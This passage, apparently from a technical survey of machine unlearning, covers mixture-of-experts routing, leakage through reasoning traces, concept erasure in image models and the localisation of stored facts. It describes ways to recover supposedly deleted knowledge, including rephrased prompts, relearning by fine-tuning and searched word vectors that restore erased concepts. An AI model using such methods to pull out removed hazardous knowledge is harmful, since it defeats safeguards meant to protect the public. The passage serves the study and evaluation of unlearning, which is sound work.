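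This supports the claim that SEUF leaves knowledge in experts it does not modify, but it is weaker evidence that GRIP removes the knowledge. Expert forcing only restores the original routing and does not train the model further, so it cannot replace a relearning test. It also requires the original router, and anyone with the original model has no need to attack the unlearned one. Zhu and colleagues therefore call it a diagnostic rather than a realistic attack.

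Ordinary prompts did just as much harm. Putting five solved questions before the real one raised the unprotected model's accuracy to 38%, and rewriting questions as poems raised it to 37%. With the same prompts, the GRIP model scored 28% and 29%, about the same as a dense model. Companies that serve a mixture-of-experts model without releasing its weights therefore also have reason to worry about routing.

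Preserving the old routes also has a drawback for untraining. The forget set helped train the routers, so a reference model retrained without it would probably send some retained inputs to different experts. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and expect the difference to matter most when the forget set is large or closely entangled with the retain set.

A third account puts the blame elsewhere. In *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that the experts most involved in the forget set get too little protection from the retain set, even before any route has shifted. An expert learns only from the tokens that reach it. If expert $j$ handles a share $p_j^{f}$ of the forget tokens and $p_j^{r}$ of the retain tokens, the gradient it receives under gradient difference is

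$$-\,p_j^{f}\,\bar g_j^{f}+\lambda\,p_j^{r}\,\bar g_j^{r},$$

where $\bar g_j^{f}$ and $\bar g_j^{r}$ are the average gradients from each kind of token and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain loss.

Suppose an expert handles 30% of the forget tokens and 2% of the retain tokens, and the average gradients are equally large. With $\lambda=1$, the pressure to forget is 15 times the pressure to retain. No single value of $\lambda$ balances both this expert and one that handles 10% of each set, because the $\lambda=15$ that balances the first would make the pressure to retain 15 times the pressure to forget in the second.

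TRACE selects every expert whose share of the forget tokens is unusually high and freezes the rest. It then gives extra weight to tokens from the retain set that pass through the selected experts, until these experts process retained and forgotten material about equally often. At a similar level of forgetting, Qwen1.5-MoE scored 58.2% on MMLU with TRACE and 49.2% with SEUF, compared with 59.5% for the original model.

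Most of the gain came from selecting the experts. With the same experts but no extra weighting, the score was 57.3%, compared with 23.0% for gradient difference on the whole model. The weighting added more on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about two points. It also helps when a developer has only general text to use as a retain set. TRACE with Wikipedia text did about as well as plain gradient difference with a purpose-made collection on biology and computing, whose tokens take routes closer to those of the forget set.

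The three groups disagree about how many experts to change. Zhuang and colleagues found that changing one works best, Xie and colleagues change several, and Zhu and colleagues allow all of them to change. Differences between the experiments may explain part of the disagreement. Zhuang and colleagues compared different numbers of experts using gradient ascent, which has no retain loss, so nothing protected the additional experts they changed. With a retain loss, changing several experts did less harm than changing one.

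The three groups also disagree about the cause of the damage. Zhuang's and Zhu's groups blame shifting routes, while Xie's group blames weak protection of experts that hardly see the retain set. Both can be true, because the outputs of such experts can drift and disrupt the routers in later layers. But the two explanations favor different methods for a developer who wants the knowledge removed. TRACE did best on general ability, but Xie and colleagues judged forgetting by the model's outputs, and any knowledge in the experts that TRACE freezes will remain.

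### When the answer is gone but the working remains

A reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace*, a passage of step-by-step working between two special markers, and then gives its answer. If $x$ is the question, $r$ a trace and $y$ the answer, then

$$P(y|x)=\sum_r P(r|x)\,P(y|x,r).$$

A deletion method that targets the answer can succeed by changing only how often the model answers correctly after correct working. Suppose a model writes correct working 90% of the time, gives the correct answer in 95% of those cases, and never answers correctly otherwise. It is right 85.5% of the time. If deletion lowers the 95% to 5%, the score drops to 4.5%, but 90% of the traces still contain the solution.

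In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) took questions about real people that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, could answer from memory, and trained the model to refuse them only in its final answer. Its accuracy on these questions fell from 80% to 5%, but the leakage score for its reasoning traces, as judged by another language model, fell only from 0.79 to 0.64.

A trace can also rebuild an answer that the model no longer gives directly. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can recall a related fact, use it to rule out an option and continue from there. Deletion methods for non-reasoning models do not train on such steps. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two reasoning models and used a language model to classify their traces on WMDP questions. They counted a trace as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly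 ruled out an option or pointed to the right answer. RMU lowered both models' answer accuracy to about 31%, but 19.7% of the smaller model's traces and 31.2% of the larger model's still leaked.

Wang and colleagues tried to stop the model from reasoning by starting each reply with an empty trace, but this hardly helped, and 18.9% of the smaller model's traces still leaked. When they penalised words such as "wait" and "but", which often introduce second thoughts, 19.6% leaked.

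Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU to reasoning traces. It splits the forget set into pieces, puts the marker that opens a trace before each piece, and has the model generate the reasoning that follows. It then pushes the activations on that reasoning towards a random point, as RMU does for the text itself. Another loss term keeps the activations on worked mathematics problems close to their original values. The smaller model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science fell to zero without this term. Its average accuracy with the term was 52.6%, compared with 52.7% before deletion and 49.5% after plain RMU. The larger model's average fell from 65.7% to 63.0% with R²MU and to 48.9% with plain RMU.

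CiPO replaces the model's reasoning with a false but plausible trace. The model first generates a false answer to a question in the forget set, then a trace that leads to it. Training teaches the model to prefer this reply to its current one. After each round, CiPO samples new replies from the model so that training targets the information the model still leaks.

Li and colleagues argue that a fluent wrong answer is better than a refusal, because a model that always refuses on one subject reveals what its developer deleted. A wrong answer is also closer to what a retrained reference might produce. But a retrained reference would have no particular false answer to give, whereas CiPO teaches one. If the subject is a real person, the model learns to say something false about them, which may be worse for that person than a refusal.

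*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) edits the reasoning trace without changing the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace and flags any that reveals material from the forget set. REDaCT cuts the trace before the first flagged sentence, adds a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal, and resumes generation from there. On questions about invented authors, one restart was always enough. The process increased response time by 5.9% on forbidden questions and 0.8% on others.

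The table gives each group's results for its own method with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. MATH-500 and GSM8K are sets of math problems.

| Method | How it acts | Leakage in the trace | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| R²MU | Scrambles activations on related reasoning | Leaking traces on WMDP: 72% before, 1% after | MATH-500: 86% before, 84% after |
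| CiPO | Trains the model to prefer invented reasoning | Leakage score on real people: 0.79 before, 0.44 after | GSM8K: 62% before, 56–61% after |
| REDaCT | Cuts and restarts the trace, with no change to the weights | Forgetting score on invented authors: 0.98–1.00 out of 1 | Answers on other subjects: 0.79 before, 0.77–0.79 after |

R²MU looks best on leakage, but the leakage measure counts any irrelevant reasoning trace as a success, even nonsense. Maccoby and Wang tested R²MU on the invented authors and found that the model broke down on 95% to 100% of forget-set questions. It repeated fragments, never closed the trace and gave no answer, none of which a model retrained without the forget set would do.

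Li and colleagues also tested R²MU on invented authors from the same benchmark and got very different results. Its forgetting scores were only about 0.4 to 0.6, and GSM8K accuracy stayed between 49% and 57%. The two groups scored forgetting differently and fine-tuned their starting models separately, but a gap this wide suggests that they also ran the method at different strengths. R²MU may have only a narrow range of strengths that prevent leaks of the deleted information without breaking the model, and neither study shows where that range is.

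The results in *CiPO* contradict its abstract, which describes the method as completely removing knowledge from reasoning traces and answers. In the test on real people, the model still correctly answered 32% of the questions it was meant to forget, and its leakage score of 0.44 was more than half the original. The method did preserve other knowledge well, and accuracy on the people the model was meant to remember rose slightly, from 79% to 81%.

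Some of the comparisons in the same work are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that the benchmark's published starting model scored 0% on GSM8K and 24% on MMLU before any deletion, so they trained a working one to replace it. Yet on the smallest forget set, all six older methods they tested ended at 0% on GSM8K and about 24% on MMLU, like the broken model. Whatever the reason, such uniform scores are little help in judging how much reasoning ability each method destroys.

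REDaCT is a filter, so its near-perfect results involve no deletion from the weights, as Maccoby and Wang state. The operator must keep a classifier trained on the deleted material and hold back each trace until the classifier has checked it. REDaCT still worked when questions combined several facts in new ways, with no leaks in the answers and trace scores of 0.92 to 0.99. Where a filter is enough, REDaCT does the least damage of the three.

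### Steering away from a picture or losing the ability to draw it

A text-to-image *diffusion model* learns to predict the random noise that developers have added to a picture, given the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the noise it predicts until an image emerges.

At each step, the model usually makes two predictions. One, $\epsilon(x_t)$, uses only the noisy picture $x_t$, and the other, $\epsilon(x_t,c)$, also uses the prompt $c$. The sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

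$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t)+w\,[\epsilon(x_t,c)-\epsilon(x_t)].$$

Suppose that for one pixel the predictions are 0.50 without the prompt and 0.54 with it, and the guidance strength $w$ is 7.5. The sampler uses $0.50+7.5\times0.04=0.80$. Because guidance multiplies the small difference at each step, these differences determine the final picture.

In terms of probabilities, the two parts of the formula correspond to the two terms on the right of

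$$\nabla_x\log p(x|c)=\nabla_x\log p(x)+\nabla_x\log p(c|x).$$

The first term moves the image towards pictures that are likely under the model regardless of the prompt, and the second moves it towards pictures that fit the prompt. A model needs both terms to draw in a named painter's style on request, but only the first represents the ability to draw in that style.

Many erasure methods act mainly on the second term. Gandikota and co-authors proposed an influential one in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). They train the model so that, given the concept's name, it predicts

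$$\epsilon_0(x_t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_0(x_t,c)-\epsilon_0(x_t)],$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction and $\eta$ sets the strength. For the pixel above, with $\eta=1$, the prediction with the prompt becomes 0.46. If the prediction without the prompt stays at 0.50, guidance now gives $0.50-7.5\times0.04=0.20$, so the concept's name drives the picture away from the concept. The method needs no pictures of it, only its name. One version changes only the layers through which the text enters the model.

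*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways a method can erase a concept. In *avoidance*, the method interferes with the model's guidance, so the prompt no longer leads to the concept. In *destruction*, the model becomes unlikely to produce the concept whatever guides it. Both pass a test borrowed from language models, which is to enter the concept's name and check the output. That test covers only the prompt, and the model may still produce the concept in response to its other input, the noisy image.

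Their tests therefore probe the model in other ways. A tester can supply visual context, such as a picture of the concept with a section missing, and have the model fill the gap. Changing the denoising path may also lead the model to images it would otherwise miss. Finally, a separate image classifier can guide each step towards the concept. This last test fits the distinction closely, because the classifier supplies a new $\nabla_x\log p(c|x)$ to replace the one damaged by avoidance. If the concept then appears, the first term must still allow for it. Lu and co-authors also examine what the model generates in place of the erased concept.

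They conclude that tests with hostile prompts are not enough, because probes that don't rely on text can reveal a concept that such prompts miss. But each probe also gives the model some help. A picture of half a church gives the model a good deal of information about the other half, and a strong classifier may force a crude likeness of a church out of a model that never saw one. As with relearning, the fair comparison is with a model trained without the concept and given the same help.

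Earlier work had shown that erasure is often reversible. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham and co-authors froze the weights of models that had been treated with several erasure methods. They then searched for a new word vector, in effect an artificial word, that would make the model generate the erased concept, and they succeeded against every method they examined. The concept's name no longer produced it, but the new vector did. Other researchers use the same technique to teach models new objects, so some of the detail may have come from the example pictures that guided the search. But with the weights frozen, a vector can only produce images the model can already generate.

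Fine-tuning can also restore an erased concept by accident. People routinely fine-tune open image models to add a style or a character. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar and co-authors fine-tuned models after erasure on pictures that seemed unrelated to the deleted concept, and the concept sometimes came back. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar recovery in image classifiers.

Destruction should resist these attacks better, but it is likely to do more damage to the model's other abilities. To make a model unable to draw one breed of dog, a method has to change how it draws fur, muzzles and paws, which other breeds share. Avoidance can leave those features unchanged, but it is a poor choice for a published model, whose users can supply their own pictures, word vectors and classifiers.

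### The cheapest route to the knowledge

In gradient-based deletion, any change that lowers the loss counts as progress, and the change that lowers it fastest often blocks access to the knowledge without erasing it. In a mixture-of-experts model, this change can shift a router's scores. In a reasoning model, it can disconnect the reasoning from the answer, and in an image model, it can reverse the prompt's small contribution to each generation step. Erasing the knowledge takes a larger change because it is usually spread over far more weights, and it raises the retain loss because other tasks depend on many of those weights.

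Unlearning can also leave knowledge in the weights of dense language models. Deeb and Roger found that training on some deleted facts brought back others. A model's architecture determines the easiest way to reach the remaining knowledge, and therefore which test can reveal it. Expert forcing can't be applied to a dense model, which has no separate experts, and a WMDP score for final answers misses everything a reasoning model writes beforehand. Blocking one more route, as R²MU does with the reasoning trace, may still leave the knowledge in the weights.

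## Finding where knowledge is stored and removing it there

Mechanistic deletion first identifies the parameters or components that store a piece of knowledge, a step called *localisation*, and then changes only those. When researchers instead fine-tune a whole model to delete something, the gradients determine which weights change. In principle, mechanistic deletion should preserve other abilities because most of the model stays as it was, and further training should not recover the knowledge because it is no longer there. Both benefits depend on the knowledge having a location that researchers can find.

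### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Most language models are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. In 2021 Geva and co-authors proposed that a feed-forward layer works as a *key-value memory*. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write its output for a token with activations $x$ as

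$$M(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m=f(W_K x).$$

Each row of the matrix $W_K$ is a key, a pattern that the activations may match. The coefficient $m_i$ is the strength of the match with key $i$ after applying a simple function $f$, which typically suppresses negative matches. The layer multiplies each *value vector* $v_i$ by its coefficient and adds up the results. Suppose the activations for "Space Needle" match two keys, with coefficients of 2 and 0.5. The layer outputs $2v_1+0.5v_2$, where $v_1$ might make "Seattle" more likely and $v_2$ might do the same for "tower".

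A deletion method could stop the model from answering "Seattle" by changing $v_1$. It could also change the keys or an earlier layer so that $m_1$ falls to zero, but $v_1$ would remain intact and later training could reactivate it.

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing deletion methods remove knowledge from a model's parameters or only suppress its use. They converted parameter vectors in two open models into the words each vector makes more likely, and collected hundreds of vectors that each encoded a recognisable concept. Existing methods hardly changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks. This is good evidence that removing knowledge where it is stored can work, but only for concepts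 that have a recognisable vector.

### Tracing a fact through the model

*Causal tracing* looks for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure runs the model three times:

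1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one clean activation, at a chosen token and layer, and lets the model compute the rest.

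If the probability of "Seattle" is 92% in the clean run, 1% in the corrupted run and 41% in the restored run, the restored activation has an *indirect effect* of 40 percentage points. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer shows where information about the answer passes through the model.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject at the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

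Causal tracing gives only a rough location, because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, often five or ten, to get a measurable effect. It also works on activations, so it shows where information passes but not which weights supplied it. Meng and colleagues therefore tested their account by changing the weights.

### Rewriting a fact in one matrix

Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), changes a single matrix in a single feed-forward layer. It treats the layer's second matrix, $W$, as a store that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To replace "Seattle" with "Paris", ROME first runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the layer's internal activations at the last token. This gives the key $k_*$. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" while leaving its general description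 of the Space Needle much as before. Finally, it updates the matrix in one step:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

The new matrix returns exactly $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that are common in ordinary text.

In a toy example, keys have two entries and values are single numbers, with 5 standing for Seattle and 8 for Paris. With $W=(3,5)$, the store returns 5 for the Space Needle's key, $(0,1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the update adds $(0,3)$, so $\hat W=(3,8)$ and the same key returns 8. An unrelated key, $(1,0)$, still returns 3. But a similar key, $(0.6,0.8)$, now returns 8.2 instead of 5.8, so the edit has also changed a neighbouring fact.

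AlphaEdit, which Fang and co-authors published in 2025, protects such neighbours. It builds on ROME and filters the change through a projection $P$, much as GRIP does for routers. If the columns of $K_0$ are the keys of facts to preserve, then

$$\hat W=W+\Delta P,\qquad PK_0=0,$$

so $\hat W K_0=WK_0$ and the preserved facts return the same values as before. In the toy case, protecting $(0.6,0.8)$ means that any change must be a multiple of $(0.8,-0.6)$. Adding $(-4,3)$ meets this condition and gives $\hat W=(-1,8)$. The Space Needle's key returns 8 and the protected key still returns 5.8, but the unprotected key $(1,0)$ drops from 3 to −1. Protecting that key too would rule out every possible change. Real keys have thousands of entries, which leaves more room, but the room shrinks when the facts to delete and the facts to keep have similar keys.

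ROME works well for editing facts. In a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit. Plain fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, but Meng and colleagues report that on harder cases only ROME's edits both carried over to paraphrases and left facts about other subjects unchanged. They took this success as support for their account of where facts are stored. They also conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle feed-forward layers.

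### Tracing does not predict where editing works

If tracing finds where a fact is, an edit there should work better than an edit elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

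$$\text{rewrite score}=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 20% to 96% scores $0.76/0.80=0.95$.

ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, and its edits worked even though tracing placed many facts well away from that layer, in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

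These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may come from the last layer alone. But Hase and colleagues report the same result with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also tried four other versions of the task, including one that erases a fact. Tracing was most closely related to success when the task was to make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost what tracing itself does. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

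An edit can easily override a fact from a layer where tracing finds little sign of it. This is worrying for deletion because a changed answer is no evidence that the edit reached the original stored fact.

### Looking a fact up and reading it out

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that tracing had targeted the wrong stage of recall. Recall has at least two stages. Early feed-forward layers look up facts about a subject and add them to its activations, and later components read out the fact the question asks for and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick out the read-out stage. If a developer damages that stage, the model still looks up the fact, and a question in another format may reach it by another route.

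Guo, Syed and colleagues located the lookup stage with *probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the activations at each layer. Their main dataset pairs 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or football. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, probes became much better at identifying the athlete's sport between about layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they took those feed-forward layers as the lookup stage. These probes don't suit more varied facts, whose answers don't fall into a few classes, so for those the researchers first found the components that write the answer directly and then the feed-forward layers that supply them.

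They fine-tuned only the chosen components and compared the results with those from other choices, most with the same number of parameters. In one task, the models had to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table gives accuracy on the original question format, on four-option questions about the same players, and on MMLU. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

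| Components trained | Original question | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching's choice | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Random choice | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The clearest evidence that knowledge can survive unlearning comes from the model edited using attribution patching. It never gave the right answer to the original question, but it picked that answer from four options 77% of the time. It is much less certain that limiting unlearning to the lookup layers works better than applying it to the whole model. Neither of those models beat the 25% expected from guessing, so neither shows remaining knowledge on this test. A model can also score below 25% just by avoiding the word "basketball",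 which is the right answer to every question in the forget set.

Editing individual athletes is a better test, because the right answer differs from athlete to athlete. Guo, Syed and colleagues gave 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. Models edited there gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly, so the model was still looking it up. Probes found the original sport least often after edits to the lookup layers.

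They also ran Deeb and Roger's relearning test on the edited athletes. The model relearned up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But their fuller results show that training the whole model, all feed-forward layers or even randomly chosen components was competitive with training the lookup layers. The relearning test therefore supports their criticism of causal tracing better than it supports their own choice of location. On a more varied set of facts, the model relearned no more than 7% after any method, so the test could not distinguish between the methods.

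### Does the choice of weights matter at all?

Several deletion methods for language models now first locate the relevant weights, and their developers report that this protects other knowledge. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) introduced MemFlex, which compares the gradients on the forget set and the retain set and updates the parameters where they disagree. The paper reports that localisation kept performance on retained knowledge high and stable throughout unlearning. *CLUE* (2025) finds that methods with localisation preserve general ability better than ordinary fine-tuning methods.

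Such comparisons don't show why a method does less damage. It may have found the right weights, or it may just change fewer of them. A method can also look gentler because it deletes less. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) updates the attention layers and only those feed-forward neurons that contribute most to answers in the forget set. On TOFU, Llama 2 7B's exact-match score on retained authors was 78% with this restriction and 72% without it, but the score on the authors it was supposed to forget also rose, from 10% to 20%.

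Lee, Hwang and colleagues added the missing control, an equally large set of weights picked at random. They used three localisation methods, including MemFlex, to rank the value vectors in two models of seven and eight billion parameters. They applied NPO to the top 10% to try to delete knowledge of 20 of TOFU's invented authors. To compare methods fairly, they mixed the unlearned weights with the original ones in many proportions and measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. One measure was the area under the resulting curve, where larger is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the area was 0.529 with random vectors and 0.491 to 0.525 with the top-ranked ones. Random vectors also did best in the other model.

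The three methods may have targeted the wrong place. To test this, Lee, Hwang and colleagues built models in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They first trained a model on the retain set alone, which gave them a retrained reference. They then picked 10% of the value vectors at random and taught the model the forget set by changing only those. They ran deletion twice, once on the vectors they had changed and once on a different random 10%.

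Knowing the right vectors made no significant difference across four deletion methods, two models and two measures, with every p-value above 0.3. With NPO on Llama, for example, the area was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the wrong ones. Training each feed-forward layer to reproduce the reference model's outputs directly also worked about as well with the wrong vectors as with the right ones. The researchers conclude that unlearning does not depend on one fixed set of parameters.

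The conclusion holds for the trade-off that was measured, but it doesn't establish whether the knowledge was gone. In the runs on the wrong vectors, the weights that had learned the forget set did not change. The other weights must have learned to cancel the effect of those weights, and scores based on the model's outputs can't distinguish this from removal. None of the runs met TOFU's usual standard for success either. When the models had lost 5% of their utility, forget quality was still far below 0.05, whichever vectors the method had changed.

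### Models with a known storage place

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored facts in known weights and tested whether the facts returned after deletion. They continued training two open language models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of ordinary text and personal details of 1,200 synthetic people. They divided these people into six groups and used gradient masking so that each group's details could change only its own 5% of the eligible weights, scattered at random through the model. Ordinary text could still change any weight. Shares of 1% or 2% were too small for the models to memorise the details reliably.

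Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the material to delete was stored in a known 15% of the eligible weights. The tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Each kind of detail had 100 people to forget and 100 to retain.

To measure localisation, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score $s$ for how much, or in what direction, deletion had changed it. They then calculated

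$$\Pr[s_{\text{in}}>s_{\text{out}}]+\tfrac12\Pr[s_{\text{in}}=s_{\text{out}}],$$

where "in" is a random weight from the part that stores the forget set and "out" is a random weight from elsewhere. A result of 1 means the scores separate the two kinds of weight perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported the most favourable for each method.

The table compares AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO with OracleGrad on email addresses, with the smaller model first. SimNPO does not try to locate the knowledge. OracleGrad runs gradient difference but can change only the weights that store the forget set. "Still reproduced" is the share of tokens in the deleted answers that the model still got right.

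| Method | Localisation score | Still reproduced | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63% / 37% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 37% / 2% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 18% / 10% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 / 0.911 | 2% / 2% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

The localisation scores were almost the same for the other kinds of detail. No ordinary method scored above 0.516, and the two that try to locate knowledge never scored above 0.501. AlphaEdit also failed to separate what it should delete from what it should keep. In the smaller model, it left intact 63% of the email tokens it was meant to delete but only 59% of the material it was meant to keep. Boglioni and colleagues found that the two sets produced overlapping activations because their questions had the same format, which makes it hard for AlphaEdit's projection to protect one set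 while changing the other.

To test whether the details would come back, they then fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other synthetic people and prompted it 200 times for each of the 100 forgotten people. They counted a leak if the right detail appeared even once. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large part of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least.

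OracleGrad's localisation score is high because the method is allowed to change only the right weights. If 83% of those weights changed and the rest didn't, for instance, the score would be $0.83+0.17/2=0.915$. The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also follow partly from their design. AlphaEdit changes whole matrices in a few layers and MemFlex selects whole modules, so neither could easily pick out single weights scattered at random. But Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the modules these methods changed, and it was no better.

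The evidence that removing knowledge where it is stored makes deletion last comes from how much the models leaked under attack, and the advantage is uneven. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did. In the larger model, MemFlex leaked no phone numbers. The larger model leaked less in general, and Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether it had lost more of the information or whether their attack was too weak for it.

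Besides knowing the location, OracleGrad uses a different loss from SimNPO, and no run applied the same loss to an equally large set of randomly chosen weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues included that control but judged deletion by outputs, while Boglioni and colleagues tested for recovery without the control. An experiment with both the control and a recovery test would show how much of the resistance to leaks comes from changing the right weights.

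These results suggest that knowing where a fact is stored can help its deletion last and limit the damage, but that current methods do not find the location. The results also come from models in which researchers had made storage local. After ordinary training, a fact may have no compact location and may be entangled with facts the developer wants to keep. LACUNA limited such entanglement by storing information about the people to be forgotten and the people to be retained in separate weights.

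*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) therefore treats evidence about where knowledge is stored as only one input to choosing which weights to update, and studies whether that choice should change as unlearning proceeds. Boglioni and colleagues instead suggest that developers may do better to confine sensitive data to particular weights or modules during training than to search for it afterwards.

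## Training a model so that knowledge can be removed later

A developer can decide during training which weights will store a piece of knowledge, rather than searching for it in the finished model. Boglioni and colleagues did this with synthetic personal details to grade other deletion methods, but the technique can also be used to delete knowledge, by setting those weights to zero once training ends.

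### Controlling which weights an example can change

Training finds the gradients by working backwards through the network from the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed weakening or blocking this backward signal at chosen points, depending on the example. If a unit $v$ feeds into several other units $u$, its modified gradient is

$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

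where $L$ is the loss and the developer sets each $\alpha$. When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose a unit feeds two others, which contribute 0.3 and 0.5 to its gradient. Setting the second $\alpha$ to zero for biology examples reduces the gradient on those examples from 0.8 to 0.3. The model's predictions still use every connection, because the change affects only the backward pass.

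To delete a topic, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to some layers, route the topic's gradients to them during training, and then delete them. In their largest language test, they routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza", to 80 units in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those units raised loss by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text from WMDP and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage. They then trained it on two of the biology documents to see how much would come back. Loss settled 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on web text, so the removal was selective. It was also modest, because a rise of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by only about 16%.

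### Reserving one attention head and 64 units per block

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed the variant called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, which Wybitul and colleagues later used to vary entanglement. Their main test removes biology from a 254-million-parameter transformer that they trained on English Wikipedia. The model has 16 blocks, each with an attention layer of 32 heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward layer of 4,096 hidden units. In every block, they reserve one head and 64 hidden units for biology. Training then treats three groups of articles differently:

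1. For articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change. The procedure computes all the gradients and sets those of the other weights to zero.
2. For a random 10% of the remaining articles, the reserved weights are off during the prediction. Only the other weights change, and they learn to work without the reserved ones.
3. For the other 90%, training is normal and can change any weight.

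After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

If a biology article gives a reserved weight a gradient of 0.2 and an ordinary weight a gradient of 0.5, the method keeps the first gradient and sets the second to 0. An earlier version by Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradients of activations instead. This also alters the signal that reaches earlier layers, and it still lets biology examples change some weights outside the reserved part. On the Wikipedia task, the earlier version's losses at the end of training were about the same as those of a model trained on filtered data a fifth of the way through training.

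### Why unlabelled examples settle in the reserved part

Labels will miss some of the material. An unlabelled passage about biology falls into the second or third group, and if it falls into the third, training on it may change every weight. Even so, much of what the model learns from the passage tends to end up in the reserved part, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*.

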